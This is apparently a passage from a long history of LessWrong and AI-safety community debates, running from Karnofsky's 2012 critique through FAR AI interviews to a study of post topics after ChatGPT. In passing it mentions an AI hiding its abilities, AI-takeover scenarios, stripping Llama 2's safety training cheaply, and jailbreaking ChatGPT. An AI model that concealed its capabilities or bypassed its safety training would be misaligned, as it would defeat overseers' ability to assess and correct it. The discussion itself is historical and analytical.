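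Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought that even a very intelligent program could be a tool, and that nearly all existing software was. He also thought that tools might change the world so much before a superintelligence arrived that any theory of Friendliness would be obsolete. He saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

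He doubted the organisation as well. It had few impressive endorsements and seemed to believe, without much evidence, that its people were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He recommended that donors who cared about human extinction put their money in a fund and wait for something better.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, had read a draft. He agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never answered clearly in writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he listed changes already under way, and in the comments on his own *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he said he was hiring a bookkeeper. Yudkowsky wrote a separate reply about tools. Years earlier, he had argued that even a machine that only answered questions would need goals to decide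 what to find out and how to think. Karnofsky had read this argument and thought it vague. He offered to read up to 50,000 words of official response, and the Institute sent him 13,940.

The members' reaction is some evidence against the idea that LessWrong punished dissent. They made the critique one of the site's highest-rated posts, and in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* a member called it "excellent" and began opening a separate thread for each objection. One reader wrote that he came for the philosophy and cognitive science, had no clear opinion of the Institute, and had often heard on the forum that it deserved donations. But Karnofsky was unusually easy to welcome because he could direct a lot of money, had read most of the Sequences, and considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause. Members might have reacted differently to an unknown newcomer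 who thought the whole subject silly.

Karnofsky eventually changed his mind more than MIRI did. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder he then led, gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its technical research. Karnofsky (2016) explained how he had come to regard AI risk as much more important. He recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met had argued that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. For some time he had thought this was his main disagreement with them.

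The forum doesn't fully explain his change of mind, since he also spent those years talking to AI researchers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Institute, is a clearer case. In an interview that GiveWell (2011) published, he told Karnofsky that the Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. Even if the early writers reached few people, some of those people had a lot of money to give.

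### Decline and relaunch

At its peak, LessWrong had more than 15,000 page views a day. Around 2013, many of its main writers stopped posting. According to the LessWrong Wiki, this was because the community was increasingly meeting in person in the Bay Area, other projects took up members' time, and prominent writers wanted blogs where they didn't have to consider whether a subject suited the forum. Alexander's move to Slate Star Codex was part of this shift away from LessWrong. In October 2013, Yudkowsky said in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* that he might publish the first draft of a list of open problems in Friendly AI on Facebook.

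The voting system was also failing. In 2014 the moderators banned a user for harassing others by downvoting their posts in bulk, and he apparently returned under another name. By December 2016 the site had switched off downvotes.

Interest in AI risk was spreading in these years, although someone who counted only LessWrong posts would conclude that it was fading. Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and in 2015 thousands of people signed an open letter on AI research. Discussion had moved to places the forum's archive doesn't cover, including Facebook threads and conversations in shared houses, and much of it is now hard to find or was never written down.

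The new LessWrong opened in public beta in September 2017, and within weeks Yudkowsky was serializing a book there. The Alignment Forum followed in 2018, when companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind employed people to work on alignment full time. Part of the debate now took place among professionals, who could discuss AI systems that already existed.

### From AlphaGo to GPT-3

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game in 2017 only by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate, because a fairly simple program had quickly surpassed centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that skill at one game showed little about general intelligence.

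OpenAI's language models were harder to dismiss as narrow. GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) learned to predict the next piece of text in huge collections of writing. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but about a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), and it could translate, answer questions and write simple code. In early 2020 OpenAI's researchers published scaling laws, formulas for how such models improve with size. Over a very wide range of sizes, a model with ten times as many parameters had about 16% less prediction error, if it had enough data.

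People who expected gradual progress and people who expected sudden jumps could both cite these results. The curve was smooth, which fit the gradual view. But nobody could use it to predict when a model would learn to do arithmetic or deceive its users, and those abilities might still appear suddenly.

By then Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, had taken over Hanson's role as the main defender of gradual change. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows about 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Christiano therefore expected several years of roughly 19% growth before anything faster, which would give people some time to notice and prepare. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

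Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2021, partly in a chat room. Yudkowsky replied that regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy until it was too late, and that a clever AI might hide its abilities. He also thought AI could change as suddenly as weapons did with the atomic bomb. He cited AlphaGo as a sudden jump, while Christiano cited chess programs, which had improved steadily for decades. Alexander complained on Astral Codex Ten that there are so many things to compare AI with that people can get whatever answer they want. But the debate persuaded him to give one comparison less weight. Yudkowsky had emphasized how suddenly humans outstripped chimpanzees, and Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to produce technology, whereas companies would be trying to make AI useful at every stage.

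Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky had made the same mistake twice. In *3rd discussion*, notes on a conversation between the two, Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's 2008 claims about self-improvement and his later claims about goal-directed AI both relied on a single powerful abstraction. Ngo expected such abstractions to become much messier in the real world, leaving people an intermediate period in which to learn.

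### Early claims that fitted language models badly

In December 2008 Yudkowsky published a list of his positions without arguing for them. Among them were that a well-designed mind would need less data and computation than a human, and that intelligence depended mostly on design and deep insight. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it improved on GPT-2 mainly by being bigger. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that GPT-3 was not a well-designed mind. But he has also said that AI became capable and general much earlier, and much faster, than the view he had defended against Hanson suggested.

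Hanson's predictions were no better. He expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains running on computers, and he defended Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. He was right that a mind might need an enormous amount of content, but language models learned it from the internet.

Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents didn't quite fit GPT-3 either. The model had no obvious goals, which made it look like a tool, but with the right prompt it would write in the voice of a character who had many goals. In September 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus argued on LessWrong that such a model was better understood as a simulator of many possible characters, and was neither a tool nor an agent. Within a few years companies were turning language models into agents, because customers wanted software that did the work itself. Some LessWrong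 members had warned Karnofsky in 2012 that people would choose agents for this sort of reason.

In 2012 Muehlhauser told a commenter that governments would struggle to ban AI research because it required only "a few computers". By 2020 the most advanced models needed thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find and count.

Hibbard's idea of teaching values through examples and rewards looked better by 2022, when OpenAI was training its models on people's ratings of their answers. That method was closer to his proposal than to anything in *Creating Friendly AI*. It did not settle his quarrel with Yudkowsky, who had worried about what would happen when a machine trained this way became extremely powerful, because no such machine existed yet.

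The sceptics made mistakes too. One LessWrong commenter, writing before language models, saw no evidence that AI would soon jump from below insect level to above orangutan level. He thought that even after such a jump, AI would probably need another 50 to 100 years to surpass humans by as much as humans now surpass orangutans.

### What the archives leave out

Thousands of people may have followed the 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias, but nearly all of them left no record, and nobody knows how many were persuaded, already agreed or were reading for entertainment. The blog's two most prolific writers produced most of the surviving evidence about its readers' views on AI, so a careless historian will mistake those two writers' views for the readers'.

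Later editors cut the record down further. MIRI's book on the foom debate prints only the authors' comments and leaves everyone else's on the original web pages. It also makes small updates, such as putting "Intelligence Explosion" in the title of a June 2008 post by Yudkowsky whose web address still reads "optimization and the singularity". Someone who used the book to study when people began to say "intelligence explosion" would get the wrong date.

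Hindsight is a greater danger. After ChatGPT, people had reason to quote old warnings that AI would become powerful, but not old posts about molecular factories and brains in basements. Readers who see only the warnings will think the early writers predicted better than they did, and an opponent can make those writers look foolish by quoting the other posts. Yudkowsky's December 2008 list is useful because he wrote it before anyone knew which items would look good. Historians will get a fairer result if they score every item on lists like that, and every prediction by Hanson, Karnofsky and the commenter who brought up the orangutan, than if they start from the predictions people still remember.

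## What rules, interviews and fieldwork show about community norms

Two old LessWrong posts can look equally important in the archive even if thousands of people read one and hardly anyone saw the other. The site's software, its moderators and members' votes partly determined which posts people saw. Newcomers also learned from all three what kind of argument the community admired, and from other members which subjects to avoid.

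### How a post gets seen

A member of staff reads a newcomer's first post or comment before it appears on LessWrong. The moderators list the ones they reject on a public page, usually with a reason, so that anyone can check their judgement, as they explained during a rush of new members in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. The lead moderator wrote in the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* that the staff were trying to keep a culture uncommon for web forums.

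A draft of that guide, *[Feedback please] New User's Guide to LessWrong*, said more specifically that moderators were more likely to approve a first post if its author understood the basics of reasoning covered in Yudkowsky's Sequences. Other strengths could make up for not knowing these basics. But someone who thinks fears about AI are silly is less likely to have read hundreds of essays by Yudkowsky, so the rule may keep out sceptics even if moderators ignore everyone's views on AI. A researcher could test this by comparing rejected first posts with approved ones.

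In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator also proposed limiting newcomers by default to one comment a day and one post a week.

A post's place on the page depends mainly on its age and its karma, the score it gathers from votes. Votes from established members count for more. In the table of weights that jimrandomh and others wrote for LessWrong, a normal vote counts for 1 point from a member with less than 1,000 karma and 2 points from anyone with more. Members can also hold the button down to cast a strong vote, which counts for up to 16 points.

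| Voter's karma | Points for a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

Suppose 20 people who have just joined upvote a post, and three members with 25,000 karma each cast strong downvotes. The newcomers add 20 points and the veterans subtract 30. Leaving aside the author's own vote, the post ends up at −10, although 87% of the voters upvoted it. Casting strong votes wouldn't help the newcomers, because theirs are also worth only 1 point. If the veterans had cast normal votes, the post would have scored +14.

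The advantage grows slowly, though. A member with 25,000 karma has 250 times the karma of a member with 100, but their strong vote counts only a little over three times as much. In the comments on *Vote Strength*, one user recalled that the weights were partly meant to stop an influx of newcomers from swamping the site's culture. Another checked six weeks of his own votes and found that he rarely cast strong votes on comments, though he said he often did during community controversies. If other veterans do the same, they have little extra influence over ordinary technical discussions but much more over arguments about how the community should behave.

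The EA Forum has a similar system, and its members have argued about it for years. *Revisiting the karma system* raised the concern that it made groupthink worse, because a fairly small number of people could influence which threads everyone else saw. Its writer had published fewer than a dozen top-level posts and could already cast votes worth 5 points. In a discussion of *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, a commenter was shocked that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. The actual gap was smaller. Another commenter had noted that nobody on the forum had reached 25,000 karma, and by LessWrong's table, members below that level could cast at most 9 points. A defender of the system, who like the critics was judging from his own experience, said that weighted votes helped keep moderation manageable and that he usually agreed when he saw a post voted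 below zero.

Heavier votes favour whatever long-standing members like, which can include good criticism, rather than a particular view of AI. But on a forum where people have earned much of their karma by writing about AI risk, a newcomer who thinks the subject is a waste of time will need very good arguments, or a long time, to win support.

In 2022 LessWrong added a second vote to comments, so members now vote separately on whether they want to see more comments like this and whether they agree. A comment can have +40 karma and −25 agreement, which means that readers found it worth reading but thought it was wrong. Agreement doesn't affect the order of comments or the author's karma, so an unpopular opinion can stay near the top. The agreement score can still influence readers, as in the cascades described earlier. Posts have only one score, so a downvote on a post may mean that it is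 badly argued or only that the voter disagrees.

Moderators also "curate" a few posts a week, keeping them near the top of the front page and emailing them to subscribers. Each winter since 2019, members have reviewed and voted on posts that are at least a year old, and for the first few years the staff printed the winners as books. The review lets members reconsider a post after the initial excitement has faded, though most voters are people who liked the forum enough to stay.

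### How members are expected to argue

Moderators advise new commenters to give their reasons, explain what would change their minds, make concrete predictions and argue about ideas instead of people. Members also admire "steelmanning", which means answering the strongest version of an opponent's argument, even one the opponent never thought of. These habits help a patient critic more than someone who is angry, perhaps for a good reason, or who wants to object to the whole subject in two sentences.

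Members often attach numbers to their beliefs. Almost anyone can agree that "AI could be dangerous", but people who put the risk at 10% and 90% clearly disagree. Numbers also let people check a forecaster's record. If she gives a 20% probability to each of 100 events, about 20 of them should happen. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would survive to check the forecast.

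AI doom is also difficult to bet on. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan did so by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still living on the Earth's surface in 2030. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of doom by then is above 50%. But Yudkowsky joked that he was taking the bet because Caplan always wins, so it isn't clear what the bet reveals about his beliefs.

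Stating a p(doom) can also show which group a person belongs to. Someone who answers "30%" without asking what the question means shows that she knows the community's terms, as well as roughly how worried she is. The practice has spread well beyond the forums. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at one of his meetings on AI in Washington and tried to get everyone to give an estimate. An answer of 0.1% could sound careless to colleagues in AI safety, and 90% could sound unhinged to a senator, so people may adjust their answers to the audience.

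LessWrong also rewards long chains of argument, and some people in the field think this has gone too far. The evidence comes from *Big Picture AI Safety*, 17 interviews published by FAR AI, a nonprofit research organisation. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked AI safety specialists how human-level AI might arrive, whether it could cause an existential catastrophe, what would prevent one and what mistakes the community had made.

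Nine of them complained that people relied too much on theoretical arguments, particularly those in the Sequences and in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to the trust people placed in loose analogies, and thought they underestimated how easily a long argument can fail. An argument with ten independent, necessary steps, each 90% likely to be right, has only a 35% chance of being right. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, defended MIRI's theoretical work, saying there had been no highly capable general models to experiment on when it was done. He now thought the best research was experimental.

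The interviews are good evidence that well-informed insiders hold these views, but they can't establish how common the views are. The interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, partly for seniority and partly because they were easy to track down. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many of the interviewees criticised it. Not every subject came up in every interview, so the count of nine who complained is a minimum. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, nine complaints would be consistent with anywhere from about 31% to 74% of the field sharing the complaint.

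### What members kept quiet about

Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk was an odd example of a wider caution about information hazards. An idea that makes AI easier to control may also make it more powerful, so publishing the idea could help people racing to build AI. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, told the FAR AI interviewer that some groups, such as MIRI, had been too secretive. Secret research gets little feedback from people with other perspectives. A group with impressive results would also be tempted to share them, so outsiders have some reason to suspect that secret results aren't very good.

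People similarly worried that publicity about enormously powerful AI might attract investors as well as regulators. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR AI, thought creating hype about AI had been one of the community's big mistakes, but he still thought many groups should be less secretive.

Three interviewees said the community had long underestimated what it could achieve through the public and legislation. For years, most people in AI safety had hoped to solve the technical problem themselves and then persuade whoever built the first very powerful AI to use the solution. Jamie Bernardi attributed this to rationalists' mistrust of governments and to doubts that people could coordinate. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that researchers believed in technical solutions because they enjoyed technical work.

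Criticising the AI companies was awkward too, because many people in the community had friends or jobs there. Worries about safety had played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, compared this to a world in which people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Five interviewees thought it was probably bad that these three AI companies existed, and three complained that the community was too close to them. Bernardi was less sure about OpenAI, because ChatGPT had given the public some experience of AI and made politicians pay attention.

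Some of the silence came from employers' restrictions rather than community norms. AI companies limit what current and former employees can say, in some cases for life, so forum readers can't tell whether a silent researcher has no complaints or isn't free to make them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, the news site that published *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that the company's policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that researchers sometimes avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish.

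### The case for slowing down

On 22 December 2022 Katja Grace, who ran the research group AI Impacts, published a long post arguing that people worried about AI should think seriously about slowing it down. She thought many of them had dismissed the idea too quickly. Some assumed it would take an impossible degree of worldwide coordination, and some didn't want to make enemies of AI researchers. Grace answered that societies often hold back technologies without a world government, citing nuclear power and human cloning among other examples.

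She also questioned the argument that careful developers have to race so that reckless ones don't get there first. Whether they do depends on how much danger the race itself adds. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to finish first, and that the careful company's AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the reckless one's has a 60% chance. The overall risk is 40%. If hurrying raises the careful company's chance of winning to 70%, but the corners it cuts double its own risk to 40%, the overall risk rises to 46%.

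OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier. Many people became more willing to discuss a slowdown in the following months, but it is hard to tell how much they were responding to Grace's arguments and how much to ChatGPT, which would have alarmed them anyway.

MIRI changed more sharply in January 2024, when its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would now put policy and communications before research. MIRI thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that an international halt was needed. It had kept much of its work secret, but now it wanted the largest audience it could get. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

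In the FAR AI interviews, three people thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake and only one supported it. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would force people to test safety ideas on weak models, push development to places with looser rules and make a sudden jump more likely once it ended. Four interviewees thought some public voices were too extreme or strange. By contrast, David Krueger, an AI professor, thought people were too scared to use phrases like "AI might take over", which he considered a clear way to get attention.

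Going public also brought in people whom the community could not control. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* appeared after a violent attack, which some opponents of AI celebrated and AI safety insiders condemned. It suggested that this may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anxiety and anger into political action. If so, the community's earlier reluctance to seek publicity had left it badly prepared to do so.

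### Fieldwork on a shared culture

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues tried to describe these habits as a whole in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper in *First Monday*. They argued that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to people in the far future) and people concerned with existential risk had merged into a single epistemic community. Its members share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge, and supply that knowledge to others.

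Ahmed told Hendrix that the study began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was putting large sums into the field. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed a tight-knit group that discussed these ideas at academic and industry events. She wanted to find out how the ideas were reaching the press and politicians.

The team looked at four activities: building the community through forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagined a computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. She takes a job building language models and spends her free time reading safety papers posted on the forums. She later realises that the community that shaped her biggest decisions is also influencing how companies, journalists and governments think about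 AI, and she may never have met anyone whose job was to argue against it.

Prizes show how such a culture can invite criticism and still restrict it. In September 2022 FTX's charitable fund offered up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its staff's estimates of the risk from AI, in either direction. A sceptic could have won, but only by presenting her objection as a reason to change a probability, and by persuading judges who already thought the subject was enormously important.

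*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and uses it to warn that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. It proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders could check the work. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented early results, announced that she and her colleagues were also studying how alignment researchers work.

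Ahmed and colleagues explain well how a community like this recruits and keeps people. They chose not to study parallel communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Ahmed also told Hendrix that she had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism. That is a serious charge, because readers need to know about such ties, but we can't tell from a few examples how often it happened.

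The study came out in a special issue about power in the AI industry, and the contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors defended this by saying that some of the papers had struggled to get published elsewhere, and that earlier reviewers had objected to criticism of the computing community. An AI safety researcher could reply that people post on the Alignment Forum for similar reasons.

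### Distance from the universities

Eight of the 17 people FAR AI interviewed thought that AI safety was too insular, though they meant different things by it. Two said the community had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, a field that studies present harms such as discrimination. Two wanted more contact with universities, and two thought the field ignored what other disciplines knew. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, complained that researchers treat "human values" as a list everyone can agree on, while social scientists see values as something people keep working out between them. Another two disliked the jargon, including "p(doom)", which could make the field sound like a cult. Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, and that some people didn't want newcomers they considered stupid.

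Transformer found similar complaints in universities. Krueger recalled that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Some specialists in language processing complained that newcomers from the AI safety community didn't read their work and then rediscovered methods the field already had. Krueger had asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and were too busy.

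Money adds to the problem. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Funders and researchers often live and work in the same few neighbourhoods, and many are friends or partners. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article disclosed, so the article is harder to dismiss as an outsider's attack.

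The researchers have a reasonable defence. Universities ignored the subject for years, and government funding agencies still show little interest in it, so people who wanted to work on it had to find other money and their own places to publish. They also want to publish quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world." So many overworked conference reviewers were using ChatGPT to do their reviews that a major machine learning conference expanded its rules against it. A post on LessWrong can get detailed replies within days, but they tend to come from people who share the author's assumptions, and a reviewer who doesn't share them may notice different mistakes.

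In one study of co-authorship, AI safety researchers were only slightly more insular than AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* covered 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified papers and authors by keywords. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

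The divide depends partly on how one separates the two fields. About half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,550 papers and found concerns in both fields about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Both studies left out blog posts, so they miss researchers who publish only on LessWrong, who may well be the most isolated of all.

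### Deference, dissent and the charge of being a cult

Four of the FAR AI interviewees thought that people in AI safety didn't think enough for themselves. Turner complained of "hero worship" of a few leading figures. Ole Jorgensen thought that many people were probably deferring to others without realising it, which would make this deference hard for a survey to detect.

Some of this may begin in the university clubs that recruit students. The EA Forum post *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes reading groups whose members skim the texts, sense which answer they are supposed to reach and go along with the discussion leader. Some leave convinced of the conclusion even though the arguments confuse them. The post suggests reading the texts during the meeting and inviting people to disagree, but acknowledges that the problem might be exaggerated. Alignment researchers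 disagree about a lot, and someone who seems to reason badly may just start from different assumptions.

The forums contain plenty of open disagreement. In October 2022, two months before her post on slowing AI down, Grace published a long list of counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk. When Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting catastrophe in June 2022, Christiano replied with a point-by-point list of where he agreed and disagreed, which became one of the highest-rated posts on LessWrong. The engineer Eric Drexler went further, writing on the EA Forum that the field's habit of imagining AI systems as animal-like beings "approaches dogma". He argued that because AI systems have no evolutionary history of struggling to survive, nobody should assume that capable ones will behave as if they had.

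The FAR AI interviewees disagreed too. Seven accepted some version of the story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. This counts against the idea that everyone repeats what Yudkowsky or Christiano thinks. But people who disagree about how a catastrophe would happen may still have adopted the same few writers' belief that one is likely enough to justify devoting a career to preventing it.

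Outsiders often make religious comparisons. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics had regarded the field with the suspicion they would have of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion." Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion, did fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists and groups interested in superintelligence, and in 2019 described the hope and despair she found in their talk about the end of the world. In an earlier article she compared Roko's basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

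Singler's work helps to explain why these ideas can move people who consider themselves entirely secular. It doesn't show whether the ideas are true, since a doctor who predicts an epidemic also warns of a coming disaster and urges people to change how they live. A researcher who does fieldwork at meetings and on forums mainly meets the people who talk most, and can easily miss those who find the subject interesting but don't worry about it.

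The authorities have linked several killings to a small group around Ziz LaSota, who had been frightened by Roko's basilisk. In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote on LessWrong about secrecy and psychological pressure that she believed had harmed people there. Hundreds of comments followed, some supporting her and others disputing her account of the causes. In 2025 Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, asked in *Asterisk* magazine why the community had produced so many cults, and interviewed former members of these groups. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and thought they were most dangerous when their members lived and worked together and had little contact with anyone else.

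Half a dozen groups is a lot for a small community, but they involved a small fraction of the people who read LessWrong. Nobody knows how many such groups a similar number of young, idealistic people would have formed elsewhere. Members also did much of the investigating themselves and published their findings where other members would read them, which a cult in the usual sense would have tried to prevent.

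People who drift away from a forum are the hardest to study because most of them don't post an explanation. One former enthusiast did, writing on the EA Forum that the movement's growing preoccupation with human-level AI had left him disappointed and alienated.

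## What counts of posts and arguments show

Unlike interviews, a count of posts can cover everyone who wrote on a forum, even people who posted once and left. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study by David Harket and his colleagues that Harket posted on LessWrong, uses this method to examine how the forum's discussion of AI risk changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

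### LessWrong before and after ChatGPT

The team downloaded posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release that had the site's tags for AI risk and alignment. They found 901 posts by 454 authors and kept 884 posts after cleaning the data.

The team first used software to sort the posts and comments into 108 topics, then picked two in which activity seemed to change around the releases. They read 20 popular posts and comments from these topics, then studied six more posts closely. In one topic, the word "actor" usually meant a person, as in "bad actor", although the team had expected it to mean an AI that acts.

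They drew two categories from this reading. "Abstract" risk comes from a future AI itself. One post argued that if someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. "Tangible" risk comes mainly from people misusing existing systems. One post described removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model with a single graphics processor and less than $200.

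The team wrote 32 example sentences for each category to sort the full set. One abstract example described tiny robots taking apart all the matter on Earth to make paperclips, and one tangible example described people tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content. A small language model then measured how similar each post was to each sentence. A post's score in a category was 70% its similarity to the closest example and 30% its average similarity to all 32. For example, a post whose closest tangible match scores 0.50 and whose tangible average is 0.20 gets a tangible score of 0.41. If its closest abstract match scores 0.45 and its abstract average is 0.25, its abstract score is 0.39, so it is narrowly classified as tangible.

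Three people also classified 40 of the posts by hand and discussed them until they agreed. The program matched their consensus on 34 of the 40, or 85%. Before the discussion, any two of the people had agreed on about 80% of the posts, compared with about 48% expected by chance. The program therefore did about as well as a person, but because the test covered only 40 posts, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

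By the program's count, 28.5% of posts were tangible in the year before ChatGPT and 39.5% in the year after. Statisticians can express the size of such a change as Cohen's h, which allows for the fact that a rise of 11 points means more when it starts near zero than when it starts near half:

h = 2 arcsin √0.395 − 2 arcsin √0.285 = 1.359 − 1.126 ≈ 0.23

The effect was small by the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but it was too large to attribute to chance.

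The team preferred a different measure, each post's tangible score minus its abstract score, and excluded the 45% of posts that the program classified with the least confidence. The average difference rose by 0.044 after ChatGPT, on a scale from −1 to +1. Cohen's d, which compares a change with the usual spread of scores, was 0.41 after ChatGPT and 0.29 after GPT-4. The team called 0.41 medium-to-large, but by Cohen's rule it is between small and medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.41 means that a random post from the later year would be more tangible than a random earlier post about 61% of the time.

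The program's random mistakes probably made the change look smaller than it was. If it mislabelled 15% of posts of each kind, the true shares were about 19% and 35%, a rise of nearly 16 points. A mistake that became more common after the release would be a bigger problem. At least one of the tangible example sentences named ChatGPT, which no post could have done before ChatGPT existed. A later post about superintelligence might get a higher tangible score because it mentioned ChatGPT in passing, so part of the rise may be a change in vocabulary.

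### Why the posts may have changed

Abstract posts on LessWrong, such as those about superintelligence, fell as a share of the total, but their number probably grew. The team's significance test implies that one year had about 280 posts in total and the other about 600. If the year with 600 came after ChatGPT's release, as the rush of new members in 2023 suggests, abstract posts rose from about 200 to about 360, while posts about misuse grew faster.

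Newcomers could explain the whole increase. Suppose older members wrote 280 posts each year, 28.5% of them tangible. If newcomers wrote the other 320 posts in the second year, and 49% of those were tangible, the overall share would reach about 39.5% without any older member changing what they wrote about.

The team's figures on authors don't rule this out. It reported that 94% of authors had written posts in both categories, and concluded that the forum had one shared discussion instead of two camps. But 454 authors wrote 901 posts, an average of just under two each, so the 94% figure would require nearly everyone to have written exactly two posts, one of each kind. The figure probably leaves out people who posted only once, or counts something else. Among the posts that the program classified most confidently, the overlap was only 2.3%, but few authors would have had two posts left to compare.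 A better test would follow the people who posted in both years.

The GPT-4 result adds less than it seems to, because GPT-4 came out only three and a half months after ChatGPT and the two comparisons share most of their posts. Suppose ChatGPT raised the tangible share from 28.5% to 39.5% at once and GPT-4 had no effect. The posts from before GPT-4 would then cover twelve months at 28.5% and three and a half months at 39.5%, which averages about 31% if people posted at a steady rate. The share would still be about 8.5 points higher after GPT-4, which is 77% of the rise after ChatGPT. The team found an effect after GPT-4 that was 71% as large as the effect after ChatGPT, about what we would expect if GPT-4 had changed nothing.

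It is also unclear when the shift began. The team's monthly graph rises before ChatGPT's release, which they attribute to monthly averaging. That could be right if the rise is just the line between November's average and December's. But ChatGPT came out on the last day of November, so if November's average was already high, something else must have started the change.

The study also had no comparison forum. People on any forum could write about ChatGPT in 2023, so posts elsewhere may have changed just as much. The team counted the subjects members wrote about, not what they believed, so a member who wrote about malicious software in 2023 may have been as worried about extinction as before.

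The data end in November 2023, and the categories would work less well now. "Abstract" combines two ideas, that the danger is in the future and that it comes from the AI itself. By 2026 news outlets had reported on rogue AI agents, and a post about one would describe an AI acting on its own in the present. Still, the study is some evidence that the technology influenced what people discussed on LessWrong, as well as the other way round.

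### The Effective Altruism Forum and X

During a fellowship on using AI to help people reason, Matt Brooks and two colleagues collected the EA Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and much of 2025. Brooks described his part as trying various things to see what was interesting.

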